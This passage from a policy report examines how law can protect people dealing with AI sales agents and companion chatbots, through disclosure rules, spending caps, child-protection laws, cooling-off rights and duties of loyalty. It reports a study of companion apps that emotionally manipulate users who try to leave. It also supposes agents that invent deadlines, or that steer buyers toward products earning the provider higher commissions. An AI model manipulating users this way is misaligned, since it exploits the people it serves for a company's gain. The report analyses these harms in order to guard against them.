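US disclosure rules must also comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. Courts are more lenient about commercial notices. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertising, as long as the requirement reasonably relates to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

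*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) showed the limits of that leniency. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion, and unlicensed centres to state that they had no licence. The Court held that both requirements were probably unconstitutional. The notice for licensed centres concerned services they didn't provide, on a plainly controversial subject. The notice for unlicensed centres was factual, but California had shown only a hypothetical harm, and the long required text could drown out a centre's own message.

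A rule that sales calls must open with "This is an AI assistant" should pass these tests fairly easily, since the statement is short, factual and about the caller itself. A rule for every bot is harder to defend because it also covers satire, art and political argument. In *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), the legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo warn that enforcement could force anonymous human speakers to reveal who they are to prove that they aren't bots. They also fear that platforms and other governments could use bot labels as a basis for censorship.

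The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised a similar objection to AB 410. The California committee replied that modern AI composes its own sentences, so its output has a weaker connection to any human's protected speech. That doesn't settle the matter, because the bill would have put the duty on the person using the bot, who does have free speech rights. The committee argued more convincingly that the bill left bots free to say anything else, and that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements. It conceded that someone who carefully shapes a bot to express their own views might have a valid claim.

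The BOT Act's intent test and its limits to sales and votes make it easier to defend in court, but the intent test also makes it hard to enforce. Maine's rule is probably a better compromise because it applies only to commerce and doesn't require proof of the seller's intent.

### Federal preemption

The federal government could also override, or preempt, state rules. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

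An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, and states have kept legislating. Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington adopted chatbot laws in March and April 2026, according to Orrick. The order also called for a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws but leave child safety protections alone. Such an exception might save many of the companion chatbot rules for minors, but Maine's protection for adults who mistake a sales bot for a human would be more likely to be preempted.

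## What can defaults and limits on an agent's conduct do?

A default is the setting or outcome that applies when a person does nothing. It protects Ana even if she ignores every notice she gets, whereas a notice protects her only if she hears it and acts on it. Suppose Tomas's agent comes with a spending cap of 100 euros per purchase. The cap applies unless he removes it in the settings.

But Tomas can remove a default cap with a click, and a seller can talk him into doing so. A legal limit that he couldn't remove would prevent this, but it would also stop him from spending more when he has a good reason to, such as a 300-euro train fare that goes up at midnight. The CARD Act used both a default and a fixed limit. Credit card customers could agree to pay over-limit fees, but the limit on late fees applied whatever they agreed to.

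### How strong are defaults?

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared people's choices when an option applied unless they declined it with their choices when they had to ask for it. Where people could only accept or refuse an option, making it the default raised the share who ended up with it by an average of 27 percentage points. The default clearly worked in 46 datasets, had no clear effect in ten, and backfired in two. Defaults had larger effects in consumer decisions and when people took the default as advice or as something they already had.

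These figures may be too high if researchers tend not to publish failures. Researchers disagree about how much this inflates the measured effect of nudges in general, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open. A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues put the average effect of nudges at 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the same data for missing studies and got 0.04.

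The correction weakened the case for notices more than the case for defaults. For nudges that only give information, the corrected average effect was 0.00, with strong evidence against any average effect. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, a group that includes defaults, it was 0.12, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.43. Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked their data for missing studies and found no sign that publication bias had inflated the result, although they warned that such checks are unreliable when effects vary so much.

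Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a reanalysis on a blog about the reliability of research, argues that the near-zero average is misleading. That average assumes effects are spread evenly around it, so that nearly as many nudges backfire as work, whereas 91% of the observed effects were positive. By the blog's own method, only about 6% of the statistically significant positive results are false, though the figure could be as high as 25%. Both sides accept that some nudges work much better than others. Tomas therefore can't predict from an average whether his spending cap will hold, which depends a good deal on whether anyone wants him to raise it.

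### How US banks undid a default

US banks used to let customers overdraw their accounts at cash machines and shop tills, and charged them about $27 each time. A rule that took effect in 2010 stopped banks from charging these fees unless the customer had agreed to the overdraft service. Regulators took the idea from retirement saving, where one study found that enrolling new employees automatically nearly doubled participation, to over 85%.

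They also tried to protect the default. Customers had to take some action to agree. Banks had to describe the fees in a separate notice, offer the same account terms to customers who refused, and send a confirmation to those who accepted.

*When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) describes how banks, which had earned an estimated $20 billion from overdraft fees in 2009, got around these measures. They phoned customers who often overdrew, stationed staff beside cash machines, and blocked online banking until customers answered yes or no. New customers had to tick a box either way, so they couldn't stay in the default by doing nothing. Banks also used leaflets to urge people not to "lose" their protection. Of the customers who said they had agreed to overdraft coverage, almost half did so partly to stop the marketing, and 60% did so partly to avoid a fee that didn't exist.

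One large bank reported these results a few months after the rule took effect:

| Customer's earlier overdrafts per year | Share who had agreed to the fees |
|---|---|
| Ten or more | 53% |
| Four to nine | 41% |
| Fewer than four | 21% |

The default was thus weakest among the people it was meant for. It still did some good. At a group of large banks that a US regulator studied, 55% of the heaviest users had not agreed by the end of 2010. But one estimate put the fall in banks' total overdraft revenue at less than 15%. (That total includes fees on cheques, which the rule didn't cover.)

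Willis concludes that a protective default is likely to fail if a motivated firm opposes it and can reach the customer, the choice is confusing, and customers aren't sure what they want. Employers generally benefit when their staff save for retirement, so they had no reason to talk them out of it.

### Would a persuasive agent make this easier?

It probably would. A bank had to pay the person standing beside the cash machine, whereas an AI agent can raise the subject in every conversation, pick the moment when a payment has just failed, and answer each objection at almost no cost. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a 2026 paper, describes a further advantage, which is that the model answering a shopper's question also selects which products to highlight and adapts its language as it goes. If the company behind Tomas's shopping assistant earns a commission, the assistant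 he relies on for advice may also urge him to raise his cap.

Conversation may also weaken a default by making the decision take longer. *The Limits of Defaults* reports experiments in which defaults had an advantage when people decided quickly, but little or none when they took longer. A long sales call isn't the same as time to think, however, so the result may not apply to a seller who keeps a customer talking.

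Willis's evidence comes from bank staff, mailings and standard messages on screens, so it can't show how much more an AI agent would achieve. Agents could also strengthen defaults. Tomas's own agent could refuse a hundred offers to raise his cap and never accept one just to stop the marketing, provided its maker gains nothing when he spends more.

The best safeguard is to put the limit where the persuader can't change it. Tomas's cap could be adjustable only in his bank's app, which the shopping assistant can't operate, and any increase could take effect the next day. A seller would then have to persuade him to leave the conversation, change the setting and come back a day later.

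### Five settings for a buying agent

The table follows a purchase by Tomas's agent from the first offer to the payment. The amounts and times are only illustrations.

| Default setting | What happens if Tomas does nothing | What it costs him or fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| No purchase during the first contact with a seller | The agent brings back the offer and buys nothing | He may miss an offer that really does end today |
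| No stored consent for new sellers | His approval of one shop doesn't extend to another | A familiar shop can still sell him something poor |
| Confirmation before payment | The agent doesn't pay | He may approve without reading |
| Spending cap of €100 per purchase and €300 per month | The bank refuses anything above the cap | He can still lose €300 a month |
| One-hour pause before an irreversible act | The act goes ahead after an hour unless he stops it | He may not look at his phone in time |

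The spending cap is the most dependable of these because it works even if nobody has noticed a problem. It limits the damage from a dishonest seller, a misunderstood instruction or a hijacked agent. But the bank or card company has to enforce it, because if the cap is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, whatever misleads the agent may also make it ignore the cap.

The pause is the weakest, since it protects Tomas only if he reacts. A safer version would cancel a large bank transfer unless he approved it, which would make the pause another confirmation.

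Most of these settings should remain defaults, because people's needs differ. Someone who travels for work may sensibly let an agent spend 2,000 euros on a flight. The case for a fixed limit is stronger for the rule against buying during the first contact, because a seller's agent would then gain nothing by inventing a deadline. The rule would need an exception for people who make the contact themselves, such as someone who needs a plumber at 11 p.m. because a pipe has burst.

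### Too many confirmations

People can ignore a confirmation just as they can ignore a notice, even if they have to click a button. For example, the overdraft rule required banks to send a confirmation to everyone who agreed to the fees. Yet in a 2012 survey of people who had paid an overdraft fee in the past year, over half did not believe they had agreed.

Asking less often may therefore catch more mistakes. Suppose Tomas's agent makes 60 purchases a month, and ten of the year's purchases are wrong. (All the numbers here are invented.)

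| | Agent asks every time | Agent asks about new sellers and amounts over €50 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per month | 60 | 5 |
| Wrong purchases that trigger a request | 10 | 7 |
| Share of requests Tomas reads properly | 10% | 80% |
| Wrong purchases he stops | 1 | 5 or 6 |

The three wrong purchases that never trigger a request are all small and come from sellers Tomas knows, so they do limited harm. The result depends on how quickly people stop reading the requests. If he read 60% of them even when he got 60 a month, asking every time would stop six wrong purchases and do slightly better. A provider could test this by occasionally inserting a harmless request with an obvious error and counting how many users approve it.

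The wording of the confirmation also matters, because an agent that writes its own could ask Tomas to approve "home protection" without mentioning a 12-month contract. Ordinary software should instead fill in the seller, the price and the length of the contract directly from the order.

### Limits on companion chatbots

Spending caps do little about companion chatbots, because the main harm comes from the conversation itself. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. OpenAI's GPT played the user and said goodbye after four replies from the companion, for example with "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 responses per app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Some companions implied that they would be hurt if the user left, pressed the user with questions, or carried on as though the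 user hadn't said goodbye.

Testing with a simulated user can't show how these tactics affect a lonely person. But the method would suit a regulator well, because anyone can send a goodbye and check the response without finding out what the company intended or what the user believed. An AI label would not change any of these responses.

#### California

Governor Newsom signed a law on 10 September 2026 that restricts such conduct towards children (text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). From July 2027, a companion chatbot that admits under-18s must switch off long-term memory and push notifications by default, with some leeway on memory from age 16. It must also limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, so they are defaults for the parent but fixed limits for the child. If no parent's account is linked, nobody can change them.

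The 15-year-old in the earlier example, who talked to a companion from 4:00 to 8:30 p.m., would have to stop at 5:00 and could talk to it for only one more hour that day. A reminder would have let the child decide whether to stop. But the daily limit covers only one company's chatbots, so a teenager could open a rival's app.

This design removes one of the conditions for failure that Willis identified, because the company can't persuade the child to change the settings. However, it can still try to persuade the parent. The law requires companies to promote their parental controls, and a message that teaches parents how to use the controls could also encourage them to loosen the limits. A ban on deceptive design in those controls should prevent the crudest attempts.

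Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needs to return often, asking for purchases by presenting them as necessary to keep the relationship going, or giving disproportionate praise or flattery. These limits would cover several of the farewell tactics. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

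#### New York

New York's law relies more heavily on prohibitions. Governor Hochul signed it on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature, including suggesting that the chatbot has human emotions, implying a personal relationship with the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and encouraging secrecy. A company may offer these features only to users it has verified are adults. The restriction is therefore a ban for children and a default that adults can lift by proving their age.

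The law covers any generative AI that holds a continuing, adaptive conversation, so it applies to general-purpose assistants as well as companion chatbots. It exempts customer service bots that can't discuss anything else. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

One of the 12 features shows how a rigid limit can put a child at risk. A chatbot must not use information about a minor's health that it learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. If a 14-year-old mentions a nut allergy on Monday, the chatbot apparently can't take it into account when suggesting a recipe on Wednesday. California's memory rule avoids this problem by exempting information needed for the child's safety.

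### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Adults get more protection from Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and which causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

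These bans apply even if a company notifies users or gets their consent, and fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the conditions are hard to prove. If an AI companion's plea keeps Nora talking for ten more minutes every night, no single night does her significant harm, so a regulator would have to show that the pleas harmed her over months. In California, by contrast, a prosecutor who finds that a company did nothing to stop its chatbot from discouraging breaks doesn't have to prove that a particular child was harmed.

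### Age checks, vague terms and paternalism

Laws that protect only children require companies to know who is a child. In California, a company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that apps will mostly rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system. For chatbots in a web browser, the proposed standard accepts methods such as facial analysis or government identification, but not a user's own statement of their age.

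Popular AI (2026), in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, objects that adults may face age checks as well. Nora might have to pass one before her companion can ask how she is feeling, and people who confide in a chatbot because it seems private may especially dislike that. New York limits the intrusion by requiring companies to offer a choice of methods, at least one of which must work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. Companies must generally delete the data immediately afterwards. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), some states instead apply their restrictions to all users so that nobody needs a check. This protects adults' privacy, but they lose the restricted features too.

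Vague terms can also make companies too cautious. New York bans "flattery or sycophancy" towards minors without defining either. Popular AI asks whether "That's a smart question" would count, and notes that an earlier draft covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety. To avoid a $25,000 penalty, a company may make its chatbot cold or exclude teenagers altogether. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* that an industry group has warned that teenagers could lose tutoring tools.

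Yet a notice has already failed to fix the harm of flattery. In the experiment on people's real quarrels, warnings about a flattering chatbot didn't reliably change how right people thought they had been. A regulator could make the ban more precise by defining a test. It could describe each quarrel to a chatbot twice, once from each side, and count how often the chatbot tells both people they were right. This would detect harmful agreement without stopping a tutor from praising good homework.

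The paternalism objection is that people should decide for themselves what to buy and whom to talk to. Lawmakers disagree about how strict limits should be even for children. California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025) describes a bill that would have kept AI companions from children if the products could foreseeably encourage self-harm or behave in certain other harmful ways. Governor Newsom vetoed it, then a year later signed SB 1119, which calls for companies to take reasonable measures against such behaviour.

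For adults, the objection is strongest against limits on how they use their own agents and companions. A two-hour daily limit would be hard to justify for Nora, who may have no better company. The objection is much weaker against limits on someone else's agent, since Tomas's freedom to spend his money as he likes doesn't give a seller the right to make up a deadline.

### Limits on Ana's call

Neither state law would give Ana much protection when the seller's agent phones about the 1,200-euro repair plan. California's covers children who use companion chatbots. New York's exempts bots that can only provide information about a company's products, and it is doubtful that someone who answers a sales call counts as a "user".

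The EU's ban might apply if the agent falsely told her that the offer ended at midnight and she bought the plan for that reason. A regulator would still have to show significant harm. Losing 1,200 euros could count as significant harm for a pensioner who lives on 1,100 euros a month, but perhaps not for someone with large savings. The case would be much weaker if the agent only sounded warm and dwelt on burst pipes.

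A cap on an agent's spending can't help Ana either, because she has no agent. Her bank could help if, by default, it held any payment of more than 200 euros to a new recipient until the next day and refused to lift the hold during a call. The hold would work even against a fraudster who ignores every rule about AI, because the bank applies it. It would also delay some payments she wants to make, such as a deposit to a new dentist.

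The most useful rule for this call would let the seller's agent explain the plan and send a written offer, but not accept Ana's agreement or her money. If she then did nothing, she would have no contract and keep her 1,200 euros, whereas a right to cancel afterwards would leave her bound unless she used it. The rule would also have to stop the agent from phoning again before she replied, or the seller could wear her down as the banks wore down their customers.

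The written offer would give Ana time to check her home insurance, and someone who needed the plan would lose only a day or so. But she might not check, and if she still remembered the pleasant voice the next morning, she could accept the offer and pay for cover she already had.

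## What can cooling-off periods and the right to undo a deal do?

If Ana buys the repair plan anyway, she may have a cooling-off right, which lets her cancel the contract within a fixed time without giving a reason. Lawmakers first designed such rights for door-to-door sales. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) traces the American versions to a 1964 British law. At US hearings in 1971, witnesses described sellers who relied on the buyer's good manners as a host, stayed until the buyer gave in, or said they couldn't offer the discount if they had to come back.

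An AI agent can try most of this on the phone, although Ana can hang up more easily than she could get a salesman out of her living room. A cooling-off right gives her time to recover after the sales talk. To cancel, she doesn't have to notice the manipulation at the time, know that the caller was an AI, or prove that it lied. One US senator told the hearings that sellers would also have less reason to apply pressure if the purchase still had to make sense to the buyer later. If he was right, the rule helps even people who never cancel.

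But time weakens only some kinds of influence. A warm voice or an invented deadline will probably matter less to Ana after a week. If the agent has convinced her that the plan covers burst pipes when it doesn't, she will still believe that on the last day unless something makes her check. The seller's agent can also phone again on the third day, at almost no cost, to congratulate her on her choice.

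### The US rule doesn't cover phone or online sales

The Cooling-Off Rule of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives buyers until midnight of the third business day after the sale to cancel. It covers most sales of $25 or more in the buyer's home and of $130 or more at temporary locations. The FTC says the rule does not cover sales made entirely online, by mail or by telephone.

The rule therefore does not cover the settings in which AI agents sell. If an agent phoned Ana to arrange a visit and a human closed the sale in her kitchen, she would have three days to cancel. If the agent closed the sale on the phone, she would have no right to cancel under this rule. State law might give her one, since Sovern counts hundreds of state statutes with cooling-off periods, some for telephone sales, gym memberships or dance lessons.

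### The EU's 14 days

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 is much broader, giving consumers 14 days to withdraw from most contracts they make at a distance, including by phone. The period runs from the day of the contract for services and normally from delivery for goods. If the trader fails to tell the consumer about the right, the consumer gets 12 more months to withdraw. If the trader provides the information during those 12 months, the consumer has 14 days from then.

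The exceptions mostly protect traders who could not resell what the consumer gives back. They include custom-made and perishable goods, hotel rooms and event tickets for particular dates, and urgent repairs at the consumer's request. Consumers can also lose the right once a trader has fully performed a service, if the consumer agreed to that beforehand.

None of these exceptions obviously applies to a 12-month repair plan. If the plan counts as insurance, separate EU rules for financial services also give Ana 14 days to withdraw.

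What she owes if she cancels after ten days depends on what happened at the start:

| What happened | What Ana owes |
|---|---|
| She expressly asked for cover to start at once, and the seller told her about her right and the charge for using it | About €33 |
| She never asked for cover to start during the 14 days | Nothing |
| The seller didn't tell her about her right to cancel | Nothing, even if she cancels months later |

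If she withdrew after 10 days, she would pay 32.88 euros for the days she used (1,200 × 10/365) and get back about 1,167 euros. If she waited until the 14 days were over, she would owe the full 1,200 euros unless she had another claim, such as deception.

The EU's Court of Justice approved this method in 2020, in a case about the dating company PE Digital. A customer had cancelled a 12-month membership after four days, and the company wanted to keep 392.96 of the 523.95 euros. Charging by the day would have left it with less than 6 euros. The Court allowed one exception, for any part of the service that the contract expressly prices separately and the trader delivers in full from the start. Ana's seller could use this exception by splitting the price into 200 euros for a boiler inspection and 1,000 euros for the cover. If the inspection took place in the first week, cancelling after ten days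 would cost her about 227 euros instead of 33.

Ana also has to be able to show that she cancelled in time. An email gives her a dated record. If she calls the seller's AI agent instead, she may hear another sales pitch and have no proof that she cancelled.

The directive also lets each member state adopt a stronger rule for phone sales, one that binds consumers only after they sign the offer or agree in writing. France has such a rule. It is close to the limit proposed above for Ana's call, under which the agent could make an offer but not accept her agreement.

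### A button for withdrawing

Since 19 June 2026, traders who sell in the EU through a website or app have had to provide an online function, usually a button, for withdrawing from the contract. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023), which introduced this requirement, mainly concerns financial services, but the requirement also covers other distance contracts.

The button must be labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, and must be easy to find throughout the withdrawal period. The consumer identifies the contract and confirms the withdrawal, and the trader must then send an acknowledgement with the date and time. This removes the common difficulties of finding out how to cancel and proving that one did. The Council of the EU (2023) also expected a button to make people more aware of the right to withdraw. Someone who ignored the notice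 on day one may see the button when they open the app to book a repair on day six, and reconsider.

Ana doesn't get a button because the rule doesn't cover contracts made by phone or email, according to Mondaq. If the same agent had sold her the same plan in a website's chat window, the seller would have had to provide one. A seller that wants few cancellations therefore has a reason to close its sales by phone.

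The button is also only useful for the first two weeks. According to the law firm Freshfields, EU law doesn't require a button for other cancellations, such as ending a subscription in its fifth month. Germany does require a cancellation button, which must work without logging in, and France and the Netherlands let people cancel through the channel they used to subscribe (Inside Privacy).

### Reaching a human

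The same directive gives people a right to human help when they buy financial services through online tools such as chatbots or automated advisers. They can ask for a person before they sign and, in justified cases, afterwards. The trader must provide that help in the same language as the information about the contract.

The Connaught Telegraph's *New law gives consumers right to speak to human instead of chatbot* (2026) described the change in Ireland as a right for people shopping over the phone. The directive's right is narrower. It covers only financial services, and it is doubtful whether an AI voice on an ordinary phone line is an "online tool". Ana could rely on this right most safely if her plan counted as insurance and she bought it in a web chat.

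California's law is broader and sets a deadline. From 1 January 2027, customers there can demand a human customer service agent. The company must provide one within 15 minutes or schedule the conversation within one business day, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026).

An AI notice is clearly useful here, since people are unlikely to ask for a human if they think they already have one. The wording "This is an AI assistant. Say 'person' at any time to speak to a human" also gives listeners a way to reach one, which a bare notice does not.

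A human helps only if they can do more than the machine. Someone stuck with a chatbot that keeps misunderstanding a refund request needs a person with the authority to pay the refund. If the employee reads from the same script and earns a commission on each plan sold, Ana may be no better off. Employing people also costs money, and CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, says a general right to a human should not burden start-ups and small firms too heavily.

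### Undoing a slip

A right to undo a deal can also cover mistakes that have nothing to do with persuasion. Section 10 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, lets individuals undo the result of an error they made while dealing with another party's "electronic agent" if the agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. "Electronic agent" covers simple order forms as well as AI. The Arizona Legislature's *Effect of change or error* is Arizona's version of the rule.

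Imagine that Ana orders a water filter in a shop's chat and types 11 instead of 1, and the shop's agent takes the order without repeating the number. To undo the purchase, she has to do three things:

- tell the shop promptly, once she learns of the error, that she didn't mean to order 11
- follow reasonable instructions for returning the filters
- not use them or benefit from them in any other way

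The shop can't remove this right in its terms and conditions. It can avoid the problem by showing "11 filters, $330" and asking her to confirm, or by having a voice agent read the order back. So the rule gives sellers a reason to ask for confirmation before payment.

Section 10 has no fixed deadline, so it can help someone who notices the error after a month. But it covers slips, not decisions such as buying a poor repair plan after a persuasive call. It also doesn't clearly cover cases where the agent mishears. If Ana says "one" and the agent records "eleven", the error is the agent's, and she would have to argue under ordinary contract law that she never agreed to buy 11.

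### When your own agent buys the wrong thing

Section 10 probably won't help Tomas if his own agent makes the mistake, because it protects an individual who makes an error when dealing with someone else's agent. Under the same Act, electronic agents can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. A shop that receives a normal order from Tomas's account can therefore usually hold him to it.

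In the EU, he can often use the 14-day right instead, without having to show who made the mistake or why. American shoppers have no general equivalent for online purchases and depend largely on the shop's return policy.

Refunds under payment law depend instead on whether the customer authorised the payment. If a thief uses Tomas's card, EU rules generally require his bank to refund him and let it charge him at most 50 euros, unless he was fraudulent or grossly negligent. The case is harder if he connected an agent to the card himself. Under US rules on debit cards and bank transfers, for example, if a customer gives someone access to an account, that person's payments don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer use it. These rules were written with relatives and employees in mind, and it is unclear how they apply to software.

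The table gives the likely result in the EU for four mistakes.

| What Tomas's agent does | Can he undo it? | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Orders 12 printer cartridges instead of one | Yes, within 14 days of delivery | Tomas pays the return postage, unless the shop offers free returns |
| Books a non-refundable hotel for the wrong weekend | No, because of the exception for fixed dates | Tomas |
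| Spends €180 on shoes although he told it to stay under €100 | Yes, within 14 days of delivery | Tomas, if he misses the deadline |
| Pays a thief who has taken control of it | There is no genuine sale to cancel | Disputed between Tomas and his bank |

Tomas might also try to recover his loss from the company that provides the agent. But the company's terms may make him responsible for what the agent does, as Grok Bot's terms do for the calls it makes. A claim for compensation also raises the question of whether the company owed him a duty, which a right to cancel avoids.

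The EU's cooling-off rules require a shop to tell the consumer about the right to cancel, but if an agent places the order, the agent may be the only one to read that information. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, says in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that current rules need updating partly because they assume a human makes the decisions. The shop could address this by also sending the notice to Tomas's own email address.

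### Do people cancel?

Few people use cooling-off rights. Sovern surveyed American businesses that had to offer them, and the great majority of those that gave only a written notice said that customers rarely or never cancelled. 53% of these sellers said customers never cancelled, compared with 27% of sellers who also told customers about the right in person. Sellers who gave both kinds of notice were more than twice as likely to report that over 1% of their customers cancelled.

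The survey relied on sellers' recollections and did not assign sellers to mention the right to cancel or leave it out. Those who mention it may therefore differ in other ways, such as by selling things that people more often regret buying. Still, the survey gives some reason to require AI agents to say "you have 14 days to cancel" at the end of every call, which they could easily do.

There are at least four possible reasons for the low numbers, and they call for different remedies.

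**Satisfaction.** Perhaps few buyers cancel because most are happy with what they bought. Sovern told Marketplace (2024) that businesses might be offering better deals because customers can back out, although cooling-off periods might equally be doing no good. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to know how many buyers should have cancelled. In the repair plan example, suppose that 1,000 people buy the plan, 400 of them already have the same cover, and 1% of all buyers cancel (these numbers are invented). Even if all ten were among the 400, the other 390 would have kept a plan that was worthless to them. Satisfaction would then be a poor explanation for the few cancellations, or at best a sign that those buyers hadn't realised they were already covered.

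The gap between 53% and 27% suggests that some people don't cancel because they don't know they can. A cooling-off right then has the same weaknesses as a notice, since most people won't read about it in a long contract, and someone who forgets it by the second week is no better off than someone who never knew. The EU's 12-month extension is a severe penalty for traders who don't tell customers about the right, but only if those customers find out about it some other way. Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, though, because Sovern found that cancellations remained rare even when sellers mentioned the right aloud.

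Research at Deakin University in Australia points more directly to inertia. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports that customers who got a cooling-off period didn't change their minds, even when they considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. People may also want to stay consistent with a choice they have made. *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* (2012), an article in a law and economics journal, discusses this tendency and the wish to return a favour, which a seller might encourage by mentioning the right to cancel in a friendly way.

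Some people try to cancel but give up because the seller makes it difficult. ECC-Net, the network of European Consumer Centres, complains that sellers of online subscriptions discourage people from cancelling this way, and wants cancellation to take no more than two or three clicks. Its complaint is about subscriptions in general, so it doesn't show how many people fail to use a cooling-off right. AI could make obstruction easier, since an agent that handles cancellations can offer a discount, ask why the customer is leaving, and keep asking for as long as the customer stays in the chat.

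The evidence is strongest for ignorance and inertia together. A button removes obstruction and a spoken notice reduces ignorance, but neither makes Ana check her home insurance policy. A rule that asked her to confirm the purchase after a few days, and cancelled it if she didn't reply, would use inertia in her favour. It would also cancel some plans that people wanted but forgot to confirm.

Tomas could overcome his inertia by having his agent review each purchase on the tenth day, compare it with what he asked for, and offer to send it back. That would help only people who have an agent, and shops that block agents could stop the agent from pressing the button.

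More than four-fifths of the businesses that answered Sovern's question about cost said cooling-off periods had cost them nothing or very little. The cost is low partly because so few people use the right to cancel, so it doesn't show that the right is good value. Sovern warns that a right nobody uses can do harm if lawmakers believe they have solved the problem and stop looking for a better remedy.

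### The Digital Fairness Act

The EU may strengthen these rights through the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the final act entered into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The act is therefore unlikely to protect anyone before 2028.

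The EU has proposed rules that would make it easier to end a digital subscription, give people more protection against unwanted automatic renewals, and let them reach a human in customer service, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). The proposal would also ban traders from running online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The ban could cover a chat agent that talks people out of cancelling, but it may not cover an agent that does this by phone, because a phone call is not obviously an online interface.

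The most promising part of the EU proposal covers free trials. Nordqvist (2026), in *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid subscription*, explains that a business would have to remind the customer and get their active acceptance before a trial became a paid subscription. A customer who ignored the reminder would pay nothing, whereas one who ignores a cooling-off notice pays in full. The Deakin result suggests that this difference matters a great deal, but the proposal changes the default only for trials, not for ordinary sales like Ana's.

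It is still unclear whether the proposal would protect people who deal with AI agents. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the questions that need more study.

### Harms that cancellation can't repair

A right to cancel gets people their money back, but several of the harms from undisclosed AI agents aren't financial. If Ana told the agent that she lives alone and is in hospital every Tuesday, the seller still knows this after refunding her. She can ask the company to delete the recording, but she can't make anyone who heard it forget. A voter misled by an undisclosed bot can't withdraw their ballot after the count.

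Nora could cancel her companion chatbot within 14 days and get most of her subscription fee back. By then she may not want to, because she becomes attached to it during that time. If she becomes dependent over six months, the deadline will have passed long before the harm appears.

The right to cancel also fails in cases of fraud, for a simpler reason. If the caller who sold Ana the plan was a criminal, she won't get her 1,200 euros back, even if she cancels on the first day and can prove it. Her bank's overnight hold on payments to new recipients would have given her a better chance of keeping the money, because it would still have been in her account when she began to have doubts.

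## What would duties of care and loyalty add?

A right to cancel still relies on Ana to act. Duties of care and loyalty would bind the company whether or not its customers are paying attention, and customers may be able to claim compensation if it breaches them.

A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps not to harm someone. A duty of loyalty requires it to act in another person's interest and not exploit them for its own benefit. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog (2023) applied both duties to language models in written answers to the US Senate, explaining that loyalty guards against self-dealing and care against dangerous behaviour.

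Suppose Tomas asks his shopping assistant for a printer, and two models would suit him equally well. One costs 180 euros and earns the assistant's provider a 2% commission, or 3.60 euros. The other costs 220 euros and earns it 10%, or 22 euros. If the assistant recommends the second because of the commission and Tomas buys it, he overpays by 40 euros. The provider has been disloyal, but probably not careless, since the printer works and the assistant described it accurately. A provider that took no commissions could still be careless, for example if its assistant ordered a printer that doesn't work with his computer.

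### Who owes a duty to whom?

An AI agent can't owe anyone a duty because it isn't a legal person, but the company that provides or deploys it can, and so can the person who sends it out. What they owe someone depends on whether that person is using the agent or only dealing with it.

If Tomas's agent is selling his bicycle to a student and Tomas would accept 200 euros, the agent may still ask for 300 and keep his minimum secret, because it works for him. If it also had to be loyal to the student, it couldn't bargain for either of them, so the student needs honesty and care from it rather than loyalty.

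| | Tomas, who uses the agent | The student it bargains with |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Keep his bank details safe | Don't sell a bicycle with failing brakes as safe |
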